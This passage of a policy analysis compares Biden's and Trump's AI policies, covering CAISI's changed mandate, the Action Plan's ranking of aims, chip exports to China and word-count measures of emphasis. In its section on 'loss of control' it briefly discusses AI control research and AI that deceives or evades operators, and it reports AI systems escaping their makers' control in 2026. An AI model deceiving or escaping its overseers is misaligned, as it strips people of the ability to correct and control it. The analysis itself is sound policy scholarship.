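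The center's duties changed less than Lutnick's language suggests. CAISI remained the industry's main contact in the government for testing, stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and was to keep making voluntary agreements with developers. But the statement differs from NSM-25 in three ways:

- **Dangers.** CAISI was to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Biden's list had also included autonomous malicious behavior and the ability to build other dangerous models.
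- **Foreign models.** CAISI was to look for backdoors and other covert behavior in adversaries' systems, and to assess how the United States compared with its rivals.
- **Diplomacy.** CAISI was to oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and help to ensure American dominance of international standards.

The word "demonstrable" matters for catastrophic risk because a tester can show that a current model finds software flaws, but not that next year's model will escape its operators. That can't be shown until the model exists, when the warning may come too late. In his 2020 guidance, Vought also favored evidence over forecasts.

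Observers disagreed about how much changed when the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, presented the institute's core mission as continuing under a new name. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competitiveness "above all".

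MacKenzie's reading fits the later record on weapons and hacking. In May 2026 the center signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test models before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their 2024 agreements to match the Action Plan, and that every major American developer now took part. Commerce reported that the center had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models. NSM-25 had called for at least two. Some of the 40 may have been done under Biden, but the three new agreements suggest that the government had not lost interest in these dangers.

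Carvao's reading fits the other changes better, especially the removal of autonomous behavior from the list of dangers and the new job of opposing regulation abroad.

### How the Action Plan ranks its aims

By the purpose test, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) is clearly about winning. It opens with the claim that the country is in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and compares it to the space race. In a quotation above the introduction, Trump calls "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance a national security imperative.

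The Action Plan's three pillars are faster innovation, more infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Three principles apply to all of them: American workers must benefit, AI must be free of ideological bias, and the government must prevent misuse and theft while monitoring "emerging and unforeseen risks". Addressing risk is therefore one of the plan's stated aims, but a secondary one.

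Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103 recommendations, although other counts come to just over 90. Of the 103, 58 concern innovation, 29 infrastructure, and 16 diplomacy and security. Six of the plan's 30 sections mainly concern misuse, accidents or unreliable systems. They contain 18 recommendations, one of which appears twice, word for word. Another five promote the evaluation of AI in general. None of the 103 has a deadline, so the orders test can't separate risk from the other subjects as it could for Biden's documents.

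| Subject | Who leads | Main recommendations | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | CAISI, with agencies that know about weapons and cyberattacks | Test American models with their developers; look for backdoors in adversaries' models | Developers may decline |
| Biosecurity | White House science office for data sharing; no lead named for the grant condition | Make grant recipients use DNA suppliers that screen orders and customers | A requirement, with enforcement |
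| Interpretability, control and robustness | The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA | Start a research program; hold a contest to find flaws in AI systems | Work for agencies only |
| Critical infrastructure | Homeland Security | Set up a center for sharing information on threats to AI; issue guidance | Voluntary for companies |
| Secure design | Defense and the Director of National Intelligence | Refine guidance on responsible AI; publish a standard for intelligence agencies | Would apply inside the government |
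| Incident response | NIST; several security agencies | Add AI to standards and plans for handling cyber incidents | Some requirements for agencies, none for companies |

The ends-and-means test gives mixed results. The Action Plan calls for research on interpretability (working out why a model behaves as it does) because unpredictable systems are hard to use "where lives are at stake". With better understanding, the military could use AI systems "to their fullest potential". Sullivan had made almost the same case for safety work in 2024. The plan also supports testing American models, partly because the dangers found in them are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will soon have.

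In its section on biosecurity, however, the Action Plan treats preventing misuse as worthwhile for its own sake. It warns that AI could help malicious people make pathogens and proposes ways to stop them, without claiming that this would speed up adoption or weaken China.

When innovation and caution conflict, the 2025 documents mostly favor innovation. Biden had asked for advice on models whose weights anyone can download, because people can remove their safeguards. Trump's Action Plan says that release is "fundamentally up to the developer" and that the government should encourage such models, in the hope that they will become global standards. Its section on these models does not discuss the removal of safeguards.

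Elsewhere the Action Plan called for repealing federal rules that "unnecessarily" hinder AI, revisiting Federal Trade Commission cases that "unduly" burden it, and letting states pass "prudent" laws. Under these qualifiers, as under Vought's 2020 guidance, an official could defend a safety rule he or she thought necessary. The plan opposed burdens on AI in general but did not address what to do if a developer wanted to release a dangerous model.

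### Measures kept and dropped

The table compares the main measures of 2023 to January 2025 with their 2025 versions. The comparison is based on the text of the documents, not on how well agencies carried them out.

| Earlier measure | 2025 version | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of the most powerful models report their training, security and test results (2023) | None | Dropped |
| Voluntary government tests of frontier models before release (2024) | Tests by CAISI in partnership with developers | Kept |
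| Tests for autonomous malicious behavior and for building other dangerous models (2024) | Not among the dangers named for testing | Dropped |
| Companies that lease federal land for data centers must cooperate with tests (January 2025) | Federal land, with no such condition in the Action Plan | Dropped |
| Grant recipients buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders (2023) | The same condition, with enforcement and customer checks | Kept, and stricter on paper |
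| Priority for research on AI safety (2024) | A DARPA program on interpretability, control and robustness | Kept, and more specific |
| Safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, then steps to make them mandatory (2023) | Guidance and information sharing | Weakened |
| Protection of model weights from theft (2024) | Help for developers from Defense, Homeland Security and CAISI | Kept |
| Consultation on the risks of downloadable models (2023) | Encouragement of downloadable models | Dropped |
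| Budget office rules for agencies' own AI (2024) | Revised memoranda that, in the plan's words, reduced "onerous rules" | Weakened |
| References to misinformation and diversity in NIST's risk guidance (2023) | Instruction to delete them | Dropped |
| No close forerunner | AI in the government's plans for responding to cyber incidents | New |
| No close forerunner | Tests of Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points | New |

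Trump mostly kept work that the government does itself or that is voluntary for companies. The measures he dropped mostly put pressure on developers or concerned harms such as discrimination. The main exception is the DNA condition, which he kept even though it puts pressure on private suppliers, but they are not AI companies.

This pattern supports the reversal account on burdens for AI companies and the continuity account on misuse. Biden had placed only one real burden on developers, which could also support the continuity account. But he had also started work on critical infrastructure and downloadable models that might have led to more burdens, and the Action Plan took up neither.

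The plan's screening recommendation goes further against misuse than Biden's framework, which let suppliers simply attest that they screened their orders. Trump's officials wanted enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation", and a way for suppliers to share data about suspicious customers. Sharing data would help catch buyers who divide a dangerous sequence among several suppliers so that each sees only a harmless piece. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* proposes a central database to detect these split orders. Suppliers would have no direct access to it, which would protect customers' privacy. Congress would probably have to fund it.

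The Action Plan includes new work on incident response. It would add AI to the standards and equipment for response teams, and would have agencies' security chiefs consult their AI chiefs. For example, if an attacker corrupted the AI system that a water utility used to detect leaks, the team sent to help would need to know how to examine the model as well as the computers. These measures deal with AI failures after they happen and require nothing from the model's developer.

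### Loss of control under other names

Biden's 2023 order described an AI system that deceives or evades its operators, and NSM-25 called for tests of related abilities. The Action Plan does not describe such a system or use the phrase "loss of control".

The Action Plan directs DARPA to work on "AI control systems" and includes a contest for academics to test AI for "use control". It acknowledges that specialists "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output", which makes behavior hard to predict. It also includes plans to monitor unforeseen risks and prepare for systems that fail.

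Among safety researchers, "AI control" means methods that keep a model from doing harm even if it is trying to get around its overseers. The Action Plan's heading "Interpretability, Control, and Robustness" may well have been written with this meaning in mind, since specialists often discuss the three together. But the plan does not define the term, and the text beneath the heading is about unpredictability. A navigation system that sometimes gives strange directions is unpredictable, but it isn't resisting anyone. The plan therefore offers a research program that people worried about loss of control could support and people who think that worry absurd would not object to.

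The Action Plan uses the word "malicious" for hackers, terrorists and the hidden functions of foreign AI. It never applies the word to American models acting on their own, although Biden's NSM-25 did. Most likely, officials accepted research on that problem because it would also make AI more useful, but avoided language associated with the safety movement. They may also have doubted that the danger was real.

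The omission became harder to maintain as AI advanced. In September 2026, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). His administration had not explained how it would check whether they complied.

### What the later orders added

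Trump signed three orders alongside the Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The first, EO 14318, was meant to speed up data center construction. It revoked Biden's data center order, along with its lease conditions on safety tests and clean power, but federal land remained on offer. The Energy Department had identified 16 possible sites in April 2025, while Biden's order was still in force, and later selected four, as the Wilson Center reports.

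There is little sign that the testing condition would have delayed construction, though the clean power condition probably would have. Trump may have replaced the whole order because of its climate provisions and ended the testing condition as a result. Even so, he could have kept the testing condition with almost no harm to the American lead.

The second order, EO 14319, requires agencies to buy only language models that prioritize accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality. Akin notes that the budget office had 120 days to issue guidance, and agencies then had 90 days to adopt procedures. The order adds an aim that is neither reducing risk nor achieving dominance. It also weakens the argument that Trump simply opposed burdens on AI companies, because he used the government's buying power to influence how developers build their models. He could have used it to require tests for dangerous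 abilities as well.

The third, EO 14320, created a program to export American AI as a complete package, from chips to applications. The order extends dominance from having the best AI to having other countries depend on American AI. The Action Plan argues that allies who can't buy American technology will turn to America's rivals.

In November the Genesis Mission order required the Energy Department to build a shared platform of supercomputers, scientific data and AI models for research. Other agencies have since joined, including NIST (2026), which announced in August that it would carry out two of its contributions through its centers for AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure. The order turned the plan's support for AI in science into binding instructions. It did little to change the ranking of risk against dominance, because a president worried about catastrophe could also support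 using AI to develop better medicines.

The December order, EO 14365, matters more for catastrophic risk because states had begun to fill the gap left when Biden's order was revoked. For example, California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. EO 14365 set up a process for identifying state AI laws that the federal government might challenge, and tied the results to federal grants. In January 2026 the Justice Department created a task force solely to challenge such laws in court.

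In July 2025 the White House promised not to interfere with "prudent" state laws, but by December it was preparing to sue states. There was no national standard on catastrophic risk in 2025, so striking down a state law on the subject would have left nothing in its place. The administration could reasonably argue that fifty different sets of rules would burden companies more than one national standard. In March 2026 it asked Congress for a national standard that would override some state laws while leaving states their powers over matters such as child protection and zoning.

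Within five months of the Action Plan, Trump had issued binding orders on data centers, ideological bias, exports, science and state laws. None of the five is mainly about DNA screening, interpretability, incident response or testing models for weapons knowledge. The orders test therefore favors dominance, with two qualifications. Lutnick already controlled CAISI and could have it test models without a new order. Trump had also signed Executive Order 14292, on biological research, in May 2025, which gave the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace Biden's framework for DNA screening.

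### What agencies had done by late 2026

By 27 August 2026, agencies had completed seven of the plan's 103 recommendations and partly carried out 54, according to the Wilson Center. Another nine were in progress, and the center could not verify the remaining 33 from the public record. Most of the completed work consisted of documents, programs and requests for information.

DNA screening had advanced the least relative to what Trump had asked for. More than a year after the deadline in the May 2025 order, the Wilson Center found no government-wide framework that replaced Biden's 2024 version and added the promised enforcement. It also found no system for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers. Grant recipients still had to follow Biden's framework, including its attestations. Screening looks like the strictest measure in the Action Plan, but it had not yet changed what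 suppliers had to do, though some work may be secret.

The record on other risk measures is uneven. NIST had drafted a standard on threats to AI data centers, and the National Science Foundation had funded sites for testing AI in farming, transport and disaster response. In July, NIST also opened a platform that grades models with exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The Wilson Center's assessment does not mention the DARPA program, the information-sharing center for critical infrastructure or the new incident plans.

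Slow progress is poor evidence that officials cared less about risk, because measures meant to help the AI industry were late too. Commerce had received 78 applications for its export program but had not publicly named any chosen packages. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported in April that three steps in Trump's campaign against state AI laws, including guidance from the Federal Trade Commission, had been due on 11 March, but agencies had not completed or announced them.

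Funding is a little more informative about priorities. CAISI, which by then had been renamed again to include "Super Intelligence" in its title, received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, ABC News reports. The National Science Foundation was putting $380 million into automated laboratories, and the Energy Department offered about $1.9 billion for power grid improvements. The contrast is large, but testing software costs less than building power lines, Congress controls the budgets, and the center had been short of money under Biden too.

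The center's instability is easier to trace to the administration. In April 2026, officials hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST then also became acting director. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior staff would move to the White House and answer to its science and cybersecurity chiefs. Despite worries about the center's independence, some observers hoped that being closer to Trump would bring it influence and money.

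The center had also stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why. The published evaluations that the Wilson Center lists are all of Chinese models (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3). The White House had finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but still had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders could therefore count the center's agreements with American developers, but had little way of knowing whether its tests had led any of them to change or delay a model.

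## How the documents treat China, and what chip export decisions add

The Action Plan names China, whereas Trump's 2019 order and Biden's 2024 memorandum refer only to unnamed competitors. This difference is weak evidence of priorities, because Trump approved sales of AI chips to China the same month he published the plan. Decisions about chip exports are more informative, because both presidents had to choose between different ways of winning. Trump changed his choice several times while his stated aim remained dominance.

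### How the texts refer to rivals

In the White House text of EO 13859, Trump called three times for protecting American technology or the American advantage from "strategic competitors and adversarial nations."

Biden's 2023 order is friendlier to rival nations. It proposes promoting AI safety principles "with other nations, including our competitors", which makes rivals possible partners in reducing risk. Elsewhere in the order's principles, "competitors" are small companies that dominant firms might push out of the market.

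In NSM-25, Biden warned that competitors "are working hard to catch up" and might soon spend more on research than American developers could match without government help. But he also told the State Department to write a strategy on international AI norms, including "guidance on engaging with competitors", within 120 days, a deadline that fell a month after he left office.

Trump's January 2025 order made dominance the policy without mentioning any rival. The Action Plan is more explicit, but it names China less often than its reputation suggests. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, described it as focused on American supremacy "in the race with China". However, the plan's introduction mentions the race but refers only to "competitors", and the passages on chip exports refer to "foreign adversaries" and "countries of concern". The plan names China in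 more specific places, including a recommendation to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and a section on international bodies that accuses Chinese companies of trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

Whether a document names China probably depends more on its audience than on its aim. In their 2020 technology strategy, Trump's officials accused China of stealing technology, less than two years after an order that named no country. Biden named no country in NSM-25, but his Commerce Department had been restricting chip sales to China since 2022. Agencies that receive a directive know which country the president has in mind, and a general term also covers Russia and Iran. A public plan has to persuade voters, companies and allies, which is easier with a well-known opponent.

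The change in diplomacy is better evidence of a change in aim. Biden wanted to discuss safety with competitors, while Trump's plan directed officials to use international bodies to "counter authoritarian influence" and promote innovation. This change lasted only until September 2026, when Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) reports that China's official summary of their next meeting, in November, included a promise of more cooperation on AI. Trump may have adopted Biden's idea because AI had become more dangerous, which would support the response account. He may also have wanted something friendly to announce during trade talks.

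### Three ways to win

"Winning" in AI can refer to at least three aims:

- **Capability lead.** American developers have the best models before anyone else does.
- **Market share.** The rest of the world buys American chips, models and applications.
- **Denial.** China can't get the technology it needs to catch up.

Suppose a Chinese company wants to buy 100,000 American AI chips that are one generation behind the best. A president who cares most about market share approves the sale, and one who cares most about denying China chips refuses it. A president who cares most about America's lead in AI capability decides based on how the sale affects that lead. The sale hurts the lead if American developers are short of chips, or if the Chinese company uses the chips it buys to catch up. It helps if the profits pay for better American chips and would otherwise have gone to a Chinese chipmaker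 such as Huawei.

| Document | Capability lead | Market share | Denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| EO 13859 (2019) | Drive technological breakthroughs | Open foreign markets to American AI companies | Keep critical technology from rivals |
| EO 14110 (2023) | Lead in AI, including in safeguards | Little | Little, beyond draft rules to identify foreigners who rent computing power |
| NSM-25 (2024) | Main aim, through talent, chips and computing | Little, beyond joint development with allies | Stop theft; no public instruction on chip exports |
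| EO 14141 (January 2025) | Main aim, through faster data center construction | Little | Limits on investors who raise security concerns |
| Action Plan (July 2025) | Have "the most powerful AI systems in the world" | Export complete packages of American AI | Tighten and enforce chip export controls |

Biden's documents mostly pursue a lead in AI capability. NSM-25 states that to stay ahead, the United States must keep developing the most sophisticated AI chips and building the most advanced computing facilities. The memorandum's classified annex may also cover chip exports.

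Trump gave market share much more weight in 2025. The Action Plan's introduction claims that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". In the White House's *White House Unveils America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised the plan would ensure that "the world continues to run on American technology". Trump had already included all three aims in a single principle of his 2019 order.

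The Action Plan avoids a conflict between market share and denial by applying them to different countries. Under the plan, American companies should export to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance", and the government should deny advanced computing power to adversaries. To enforce the denial, the plan recommends exploring chips that can verify their own location and adding controls on the components of chipmaking machines. China is both a rival and an enormous market, but under this division it clearly belongs among the countries to be denied. Selling it powerful chips is therefore hard to reconcile with the plan, even if the sales can be defended as a way to win.

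### Chip export decisions from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which exports need a license and whether to grant one. Its main decisions on AI chips since 2022 were these:

| Date | Decision | Aim it favored |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Biden's officials restrict exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China | Denial |
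| October 2023 | They add more products and countries | Denial |
| January 2025 | They issue the "diffusion rule", a worldwide licensing system | Denial |
| April 2025 | Trump's officials halt sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China | Denial |
| May 2025 | They announce that they will not enforce the diffusion rule | Market share |
| July 2025 | They allow H20 sales again | Market share |
| January 2026 | They ease licensing for the more powerful H200 | Market share |
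| November 2026 | They restrict Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries, and rescind most of the diffusion rule | Denial |

The Biden administration steadily expanded its chip export controls. In October 2023, BIS also blacklisted two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Another firm, Greenberg Traurig, says that from that November exporters needed a license to supply advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips went to a branch outside China.

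The diffusion rule was the most ambitious of these measures. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule would have sorted countries into tiers with different access to American chips, and controlled exports of some model weights. Its stated purpose was to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to countries and companies that accepted safety and security measures. American companies and friendly governments protested. Exporters were due to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025, but Trump's officials announced that month that they would not enforce it. By the conflict test, Biden put denial ahead of market share, and Trump removed a restriction that cost American companies sales.

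The decision not to enforce the rule left exporters unsure which older requirements still applied. Quartz (2026) reports questions about whether Chinese AI companies had used branches in countries like Malaysia to obtain Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licenses. Blackwell chips are more advanced than the H200. In May 2026 BIS issued guidance stating that the 2023 requirement on Chinese-owned companies had been in force all along.

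#### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 chip to stay within American limits on exports to China. Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that Trump's officials halted its sale anyway in April 2025, then allowed it three months later.

The H200 was a bigger concession, because it is one of Nvidia's most powerful chips. Trump approved its sale to China late in 2025. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Officials had previously refused a license unless there was an unusually good reason to grant it. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the conditions for a license include sufficient supply for American buyers, testing by an independent American laboratory, and safeguards by sellers against unauthorized remote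 use.

The supply condition protects the capability lead by barring Chinese orders from displacing American ones. The government would also profit from the sales. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), the chips had to pass through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff.

Officials seem to have wanted Nvidia's H200 sales to China to go ahead. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed his staff to approve them faster. But AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Kessler told Congress in July 2026 there had been only "minimal exports" so far. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain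 minimal*, found that more Chinese companies had permission to buy the chips but hardly any had arrived.

Part of the reason was that the Chinese government admitted the first H200s, for ByteDance and Tencent, only in August. Each company reportedly had an American license for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in its third quarter. If the tariff applied to that whole amount, it would have raised about $600 million. In November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping these chips.

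#### The rule of November 2026

Export controls cover the physical shipment of a chip, but a company in Beijing can rent time on chips in Malaysia without importing any. In November 2026 BIS restricted this practice. Exporters now need a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a large amount of computing power to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. They also need one for most sales to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where officials see a high risk of diversion.

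BIS set the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure based on a chip's speed and the precision of its calculations. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to roughly 760 of them. If a data center in Japan plans to install 2,000 H200s and rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, the rented chips total 15.8 million, and a supplier who knows about the plan needs a license. This provision would not apply if the data center rented out only 500, which total 7.9 million. Chips in two buildings count together if the operator runs them as one system.

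This time the administration accepted a large loss of sales. Technopolis News cites a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the rule could cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data center revenue the next year. Even the lower figure is more than four times Nvidia's annual revenue from licensed sales to China at the third quarter's rate. Nvidia expected other customers to make up the difference, so the rule may hurt American market share in Asia more than it hurts the company.

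The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), still commits the country to promoting "the global adoption of American technology", but does not explain how officials should choose when that goal conflicts with denying access.

### The case for selling and the critics' reply

Lutnick defended the H20 sale as a way to keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips. If Chinese developers build their software around Nvidia's products, Huawei has fewer customers and less money to improve its own chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made a similar case for the H200, calling it "a disservice to our country" to give up the Chinese market. *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), written for the Senate in December 2026, argued that America benefits "when the world's AI infrastructure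 is built on American technology". Huang added that Americans should always get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. On this view, the United States can sell older chips to China and still keep its lead. Nvidia profits from the sales, so Huang's support for them is weak evidence, but the argument does not depend on his motives.

Critics from both parties reply that computing power is what Chinese developers lack most, so selling it to them helps them catch up. At the Senate hearing, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said of chips going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, asked why the government had let Huang put national security at risk for profit (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the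 Senate Banking Committee*).

The Chinese government refused most of the H200 deliveries, which counts against Lutnick's argument because dependence requires its cooperation. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better American ones. Supporters of sales can answer that Beijing learned from Biden's controls not to rely on American suppliers, so by 2026 it was too late for sales to create dependence. This is plausible, but it is an argument against the 2022 controls and gives little reason to sell now.

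The critics' argument also has a weakness, because denying China chips works only if the export controls are effective. According to Technopolis News, every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Blackwell chips, which the United States bans from export to China. Some of that training may have happened in data centers outside China. Huang also told the senators that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Critics conclude that the government should close these gaps, and the November rule is an attempt to do so.

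### Dominance as a goal

Between April 2025 and November 2026, Trump's officials moved from denying China chips to pursuing market share and back again, while their stated goal remained dominance. That goal gives officials little guidance on license applications because it covers all three ways of winning without ranking them.

The continuity account is right that both presidents wanted the United States to stay ahead, but they disagreed about how to compete on chips. Biden consistently gave up sales to deny China chips, while Trump was willing for more than a year to let China have chips to gain sales.

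Trump may also have let other goals override dominance. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of acting too late against Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. When asked about the dispute, Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China, and said "I understand both sides of it", according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The United States and China had a fragile trade truce at the time, and China was threatening to retaliate against the new rule.

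If Lutnick did delay for that reason, he put good relations with a rival ahead of denying it chips, which the continuity account does not predict. But the evidence is thin, since Trump was guessing at Lutnick's motive, and the Commerce and Justice Departments replied that Commerce had begun investigating Megaspeed in 2024. China had also suspended a ban on exporting gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, so keeping the truce could also have protected the American lead.

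### Why chip exports reveal little about catastrophic risk

Biden's controls on chip exports to China can't show that he put safety first, because a president who only wanted to win could have imposed them too. With fewer chips, Chinese developers take longer to build models that could help with weapons or escape control, and American developers may feel less pressure to release their own models before testing them properly. But the controls also protect the American lead.

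Trump's approval of chip sales to China is also weak evidence that he disregarded catastrophic risk. Some people who worry about that risk oppose strict export controls because they fear the controls make China less willing to cooperate on safety. The requirement to test H200 chips isn't evidence of his view of the risk either, since testing a chip can't show how dangerous a model trained on it would be.

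Of the chip export decisions, the diffusion rule was the most closely connected to safety, because it covered model weights and offered access to chips in return for safety and security measures. But those measures would also have kept models from the Chinese government. Companies and allies objected to the rule on commercial and diplomatic grounds before Trump decided not to enforce it, so his decision is weak evidence of how he weighed the risks of AI.

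A president can approve or deny any chip export license without having to choose between delaying an American model for safety and keeping the lead. Trump came closer to that choice in 2026, when competition with China led him to postpone an order on reviewing American models.

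## What word counts and coded datasets can measure

Word counts and coded datasets can show which subjects a document covers and how often they come up, but not which aim takes priority when two conflict. The wording changed a lot between Trump's 2019 order, which never used "risk", and Biden's 2023 order, which used it 15 times in its first two sections. But fewer than half of those 15 uses could refer to catastrophic risk. The available datasets also don't score all the main documents on both risk and the American lead.

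### How content analysis works

Content analysis turns texts into numbers that other people can check. A researcher chooses the texts, fixes categories such as "misuse" or "rivalry with other countries", and writes rules for assigning passages to them. Two people then code the same texts independently, and the researcher reports how often they agreed. If they often disagree, the rules are probably unclear.

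Categories usually need revising. The categories in *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks drawn from earlier publications, took three rounds to settle. Two researchers tested a draft on a set of risks and found more subcategories than they needed. Experts and likely users then reviewed it. One objected that the category "actor" mixed up AI agents with AI tools, so the team renamed it "entity".

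Two careful readers can classify the Action Plan's sections differently. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) puts seven of the plan's 30 sections in a group called "safety and security". A reader looking for sections on misuse, accidents and unreliable systems would probably choose six, five of which are also in the paper's group. The paper's other two sections are about protecting data centers and American inventions. The reader's sixth is the section on interpretability, which the paper counts as industrial policy.

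The two readings agree on 27 of the 30 sections, or 90 percent: the five that both include and the 22 that both leave out. That figure is flattering, because most of the plan is plainly about something else and even random choices would often match. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

> kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

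By chance, both readers would include a given section with probability 7/30 × 6/30, or about 0.05, and both would leave it out with probability 23/30 × 24/30, or about 0.61. Expected agreement is therefore 0.66, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.66) ÷ (1 − 0.66), or about 0.71, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers usually consider 0.71 fairly good, but the disagreement matters more here than one would expect from kappa alone, because one of the three disputed sections is the one closest in subject to loss of control.

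### Counts from four documents

Long documents repeat most words more often than short ones, so a fair comparison needs a rate:

> rate per 1,000 words = number of occurrences ÷ total words × 1,000

AGORA's text of Trump's order *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence (EO 13859)* (2019) has about 2,670 words. "Leadership" occurs five times, or about 1.9 times per 1,000 words. "Safety" occurs three times, a rate of 1.1, and "risk" never occurs. At the rate in the opening of Biden's 2023 order, a text this long would contain "risk" about 25 times, so the length of Trump's order doesn't explain the word's absence.

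The next table gives hand counts of words, with rates per 1,000 words in brackets. For the first three documents, it covers the two opening sections, where the president sets out the policy and its principles or objectives. For the Action Plan, it covers the first 11 sections of recommendations. The counts include plurals and other endings, so "dominant" counts under "dominance", "Chinese" under "China" and "raced" under "race". "Safe" does not count as "safety", nor "leader" as "leadership". The counts include words in the names of other documents but exclude those in a document's own title.

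| Word | EO 13859 (2019), about 690 words | EO 14110 (2023), about 1,590 words | NSM-25 (2024), about 1,220 words | Action Plan (July 2025), about 3,100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0 | 15 (9.4) | 4 (3.3) | 3 (1.0) |
| Catastrophe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety | 1 (1.4) | 3 (1.9) | 7 (5.7) | 0 |
| Leadership | 3 (4.3) | 2 (1.3) | 2 (1.6) | 2 (0.6) |
| Dominance | 0 | 1 (0.6) | 0 | 0 |
| Race | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 (0.3) |
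| China | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 (0.6) |

The word "risk" is common under Biden and rare under Trump, which fits the reversal account, but the largest fall came within Biden's term, from 9.4 to 3.3 within a year. The rate is a poor measure of his priorities, because over the same period he added government tests to the reporting duty and the rate for "safety" tripled.

The table shows zero uses of "dominance" in the Action Plan only because it leaves out the plan's introduction, which describes a race for global dominance. The Action Plan column is also the least comparable, because it covers recommendations while the others cover statements of aims. Counting whole documents would avoid this problem, but long lists of instructions to agencies would then outweigh the few paragraphs in which a president explains what the instructions are for.

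### What the counted words refer to

The only word counted under "dominance" in the opening of Biden's 2023 order comes from his warning about "dominant firms", so it concerns market power. "Competitors" is just as unreliable, since the order uses it for both companies and foreign countries.

The 15 uses of "risk" in the same two sections cover many subjects:

| What "risk" refers to | Uses |
|---|---|
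| AI's risks in general | 4 |
| Privacy and civil liberties | 4 |
| National security, including biotechnology and cyberattacks | 2 |
| The government's own use of AI | 2 |
| Market power | 1 |
| Health and safety at work | 1 |
| The title of another document | 1 |

Only the two uses about national security clearly include the dangers that could become catastrophic, which is a rate of 1.3. The four general uses may include them too, which would raise the rate to 3.8. The definitions that follow could also inflate a computer's count of "risk", because they include the term "Sector Risk Management Agency", which means a federal agency responsible for protecting a sector such as energy or banking. Each mention would add to the count even if the sentence had nothing to do with the dangers of AI.

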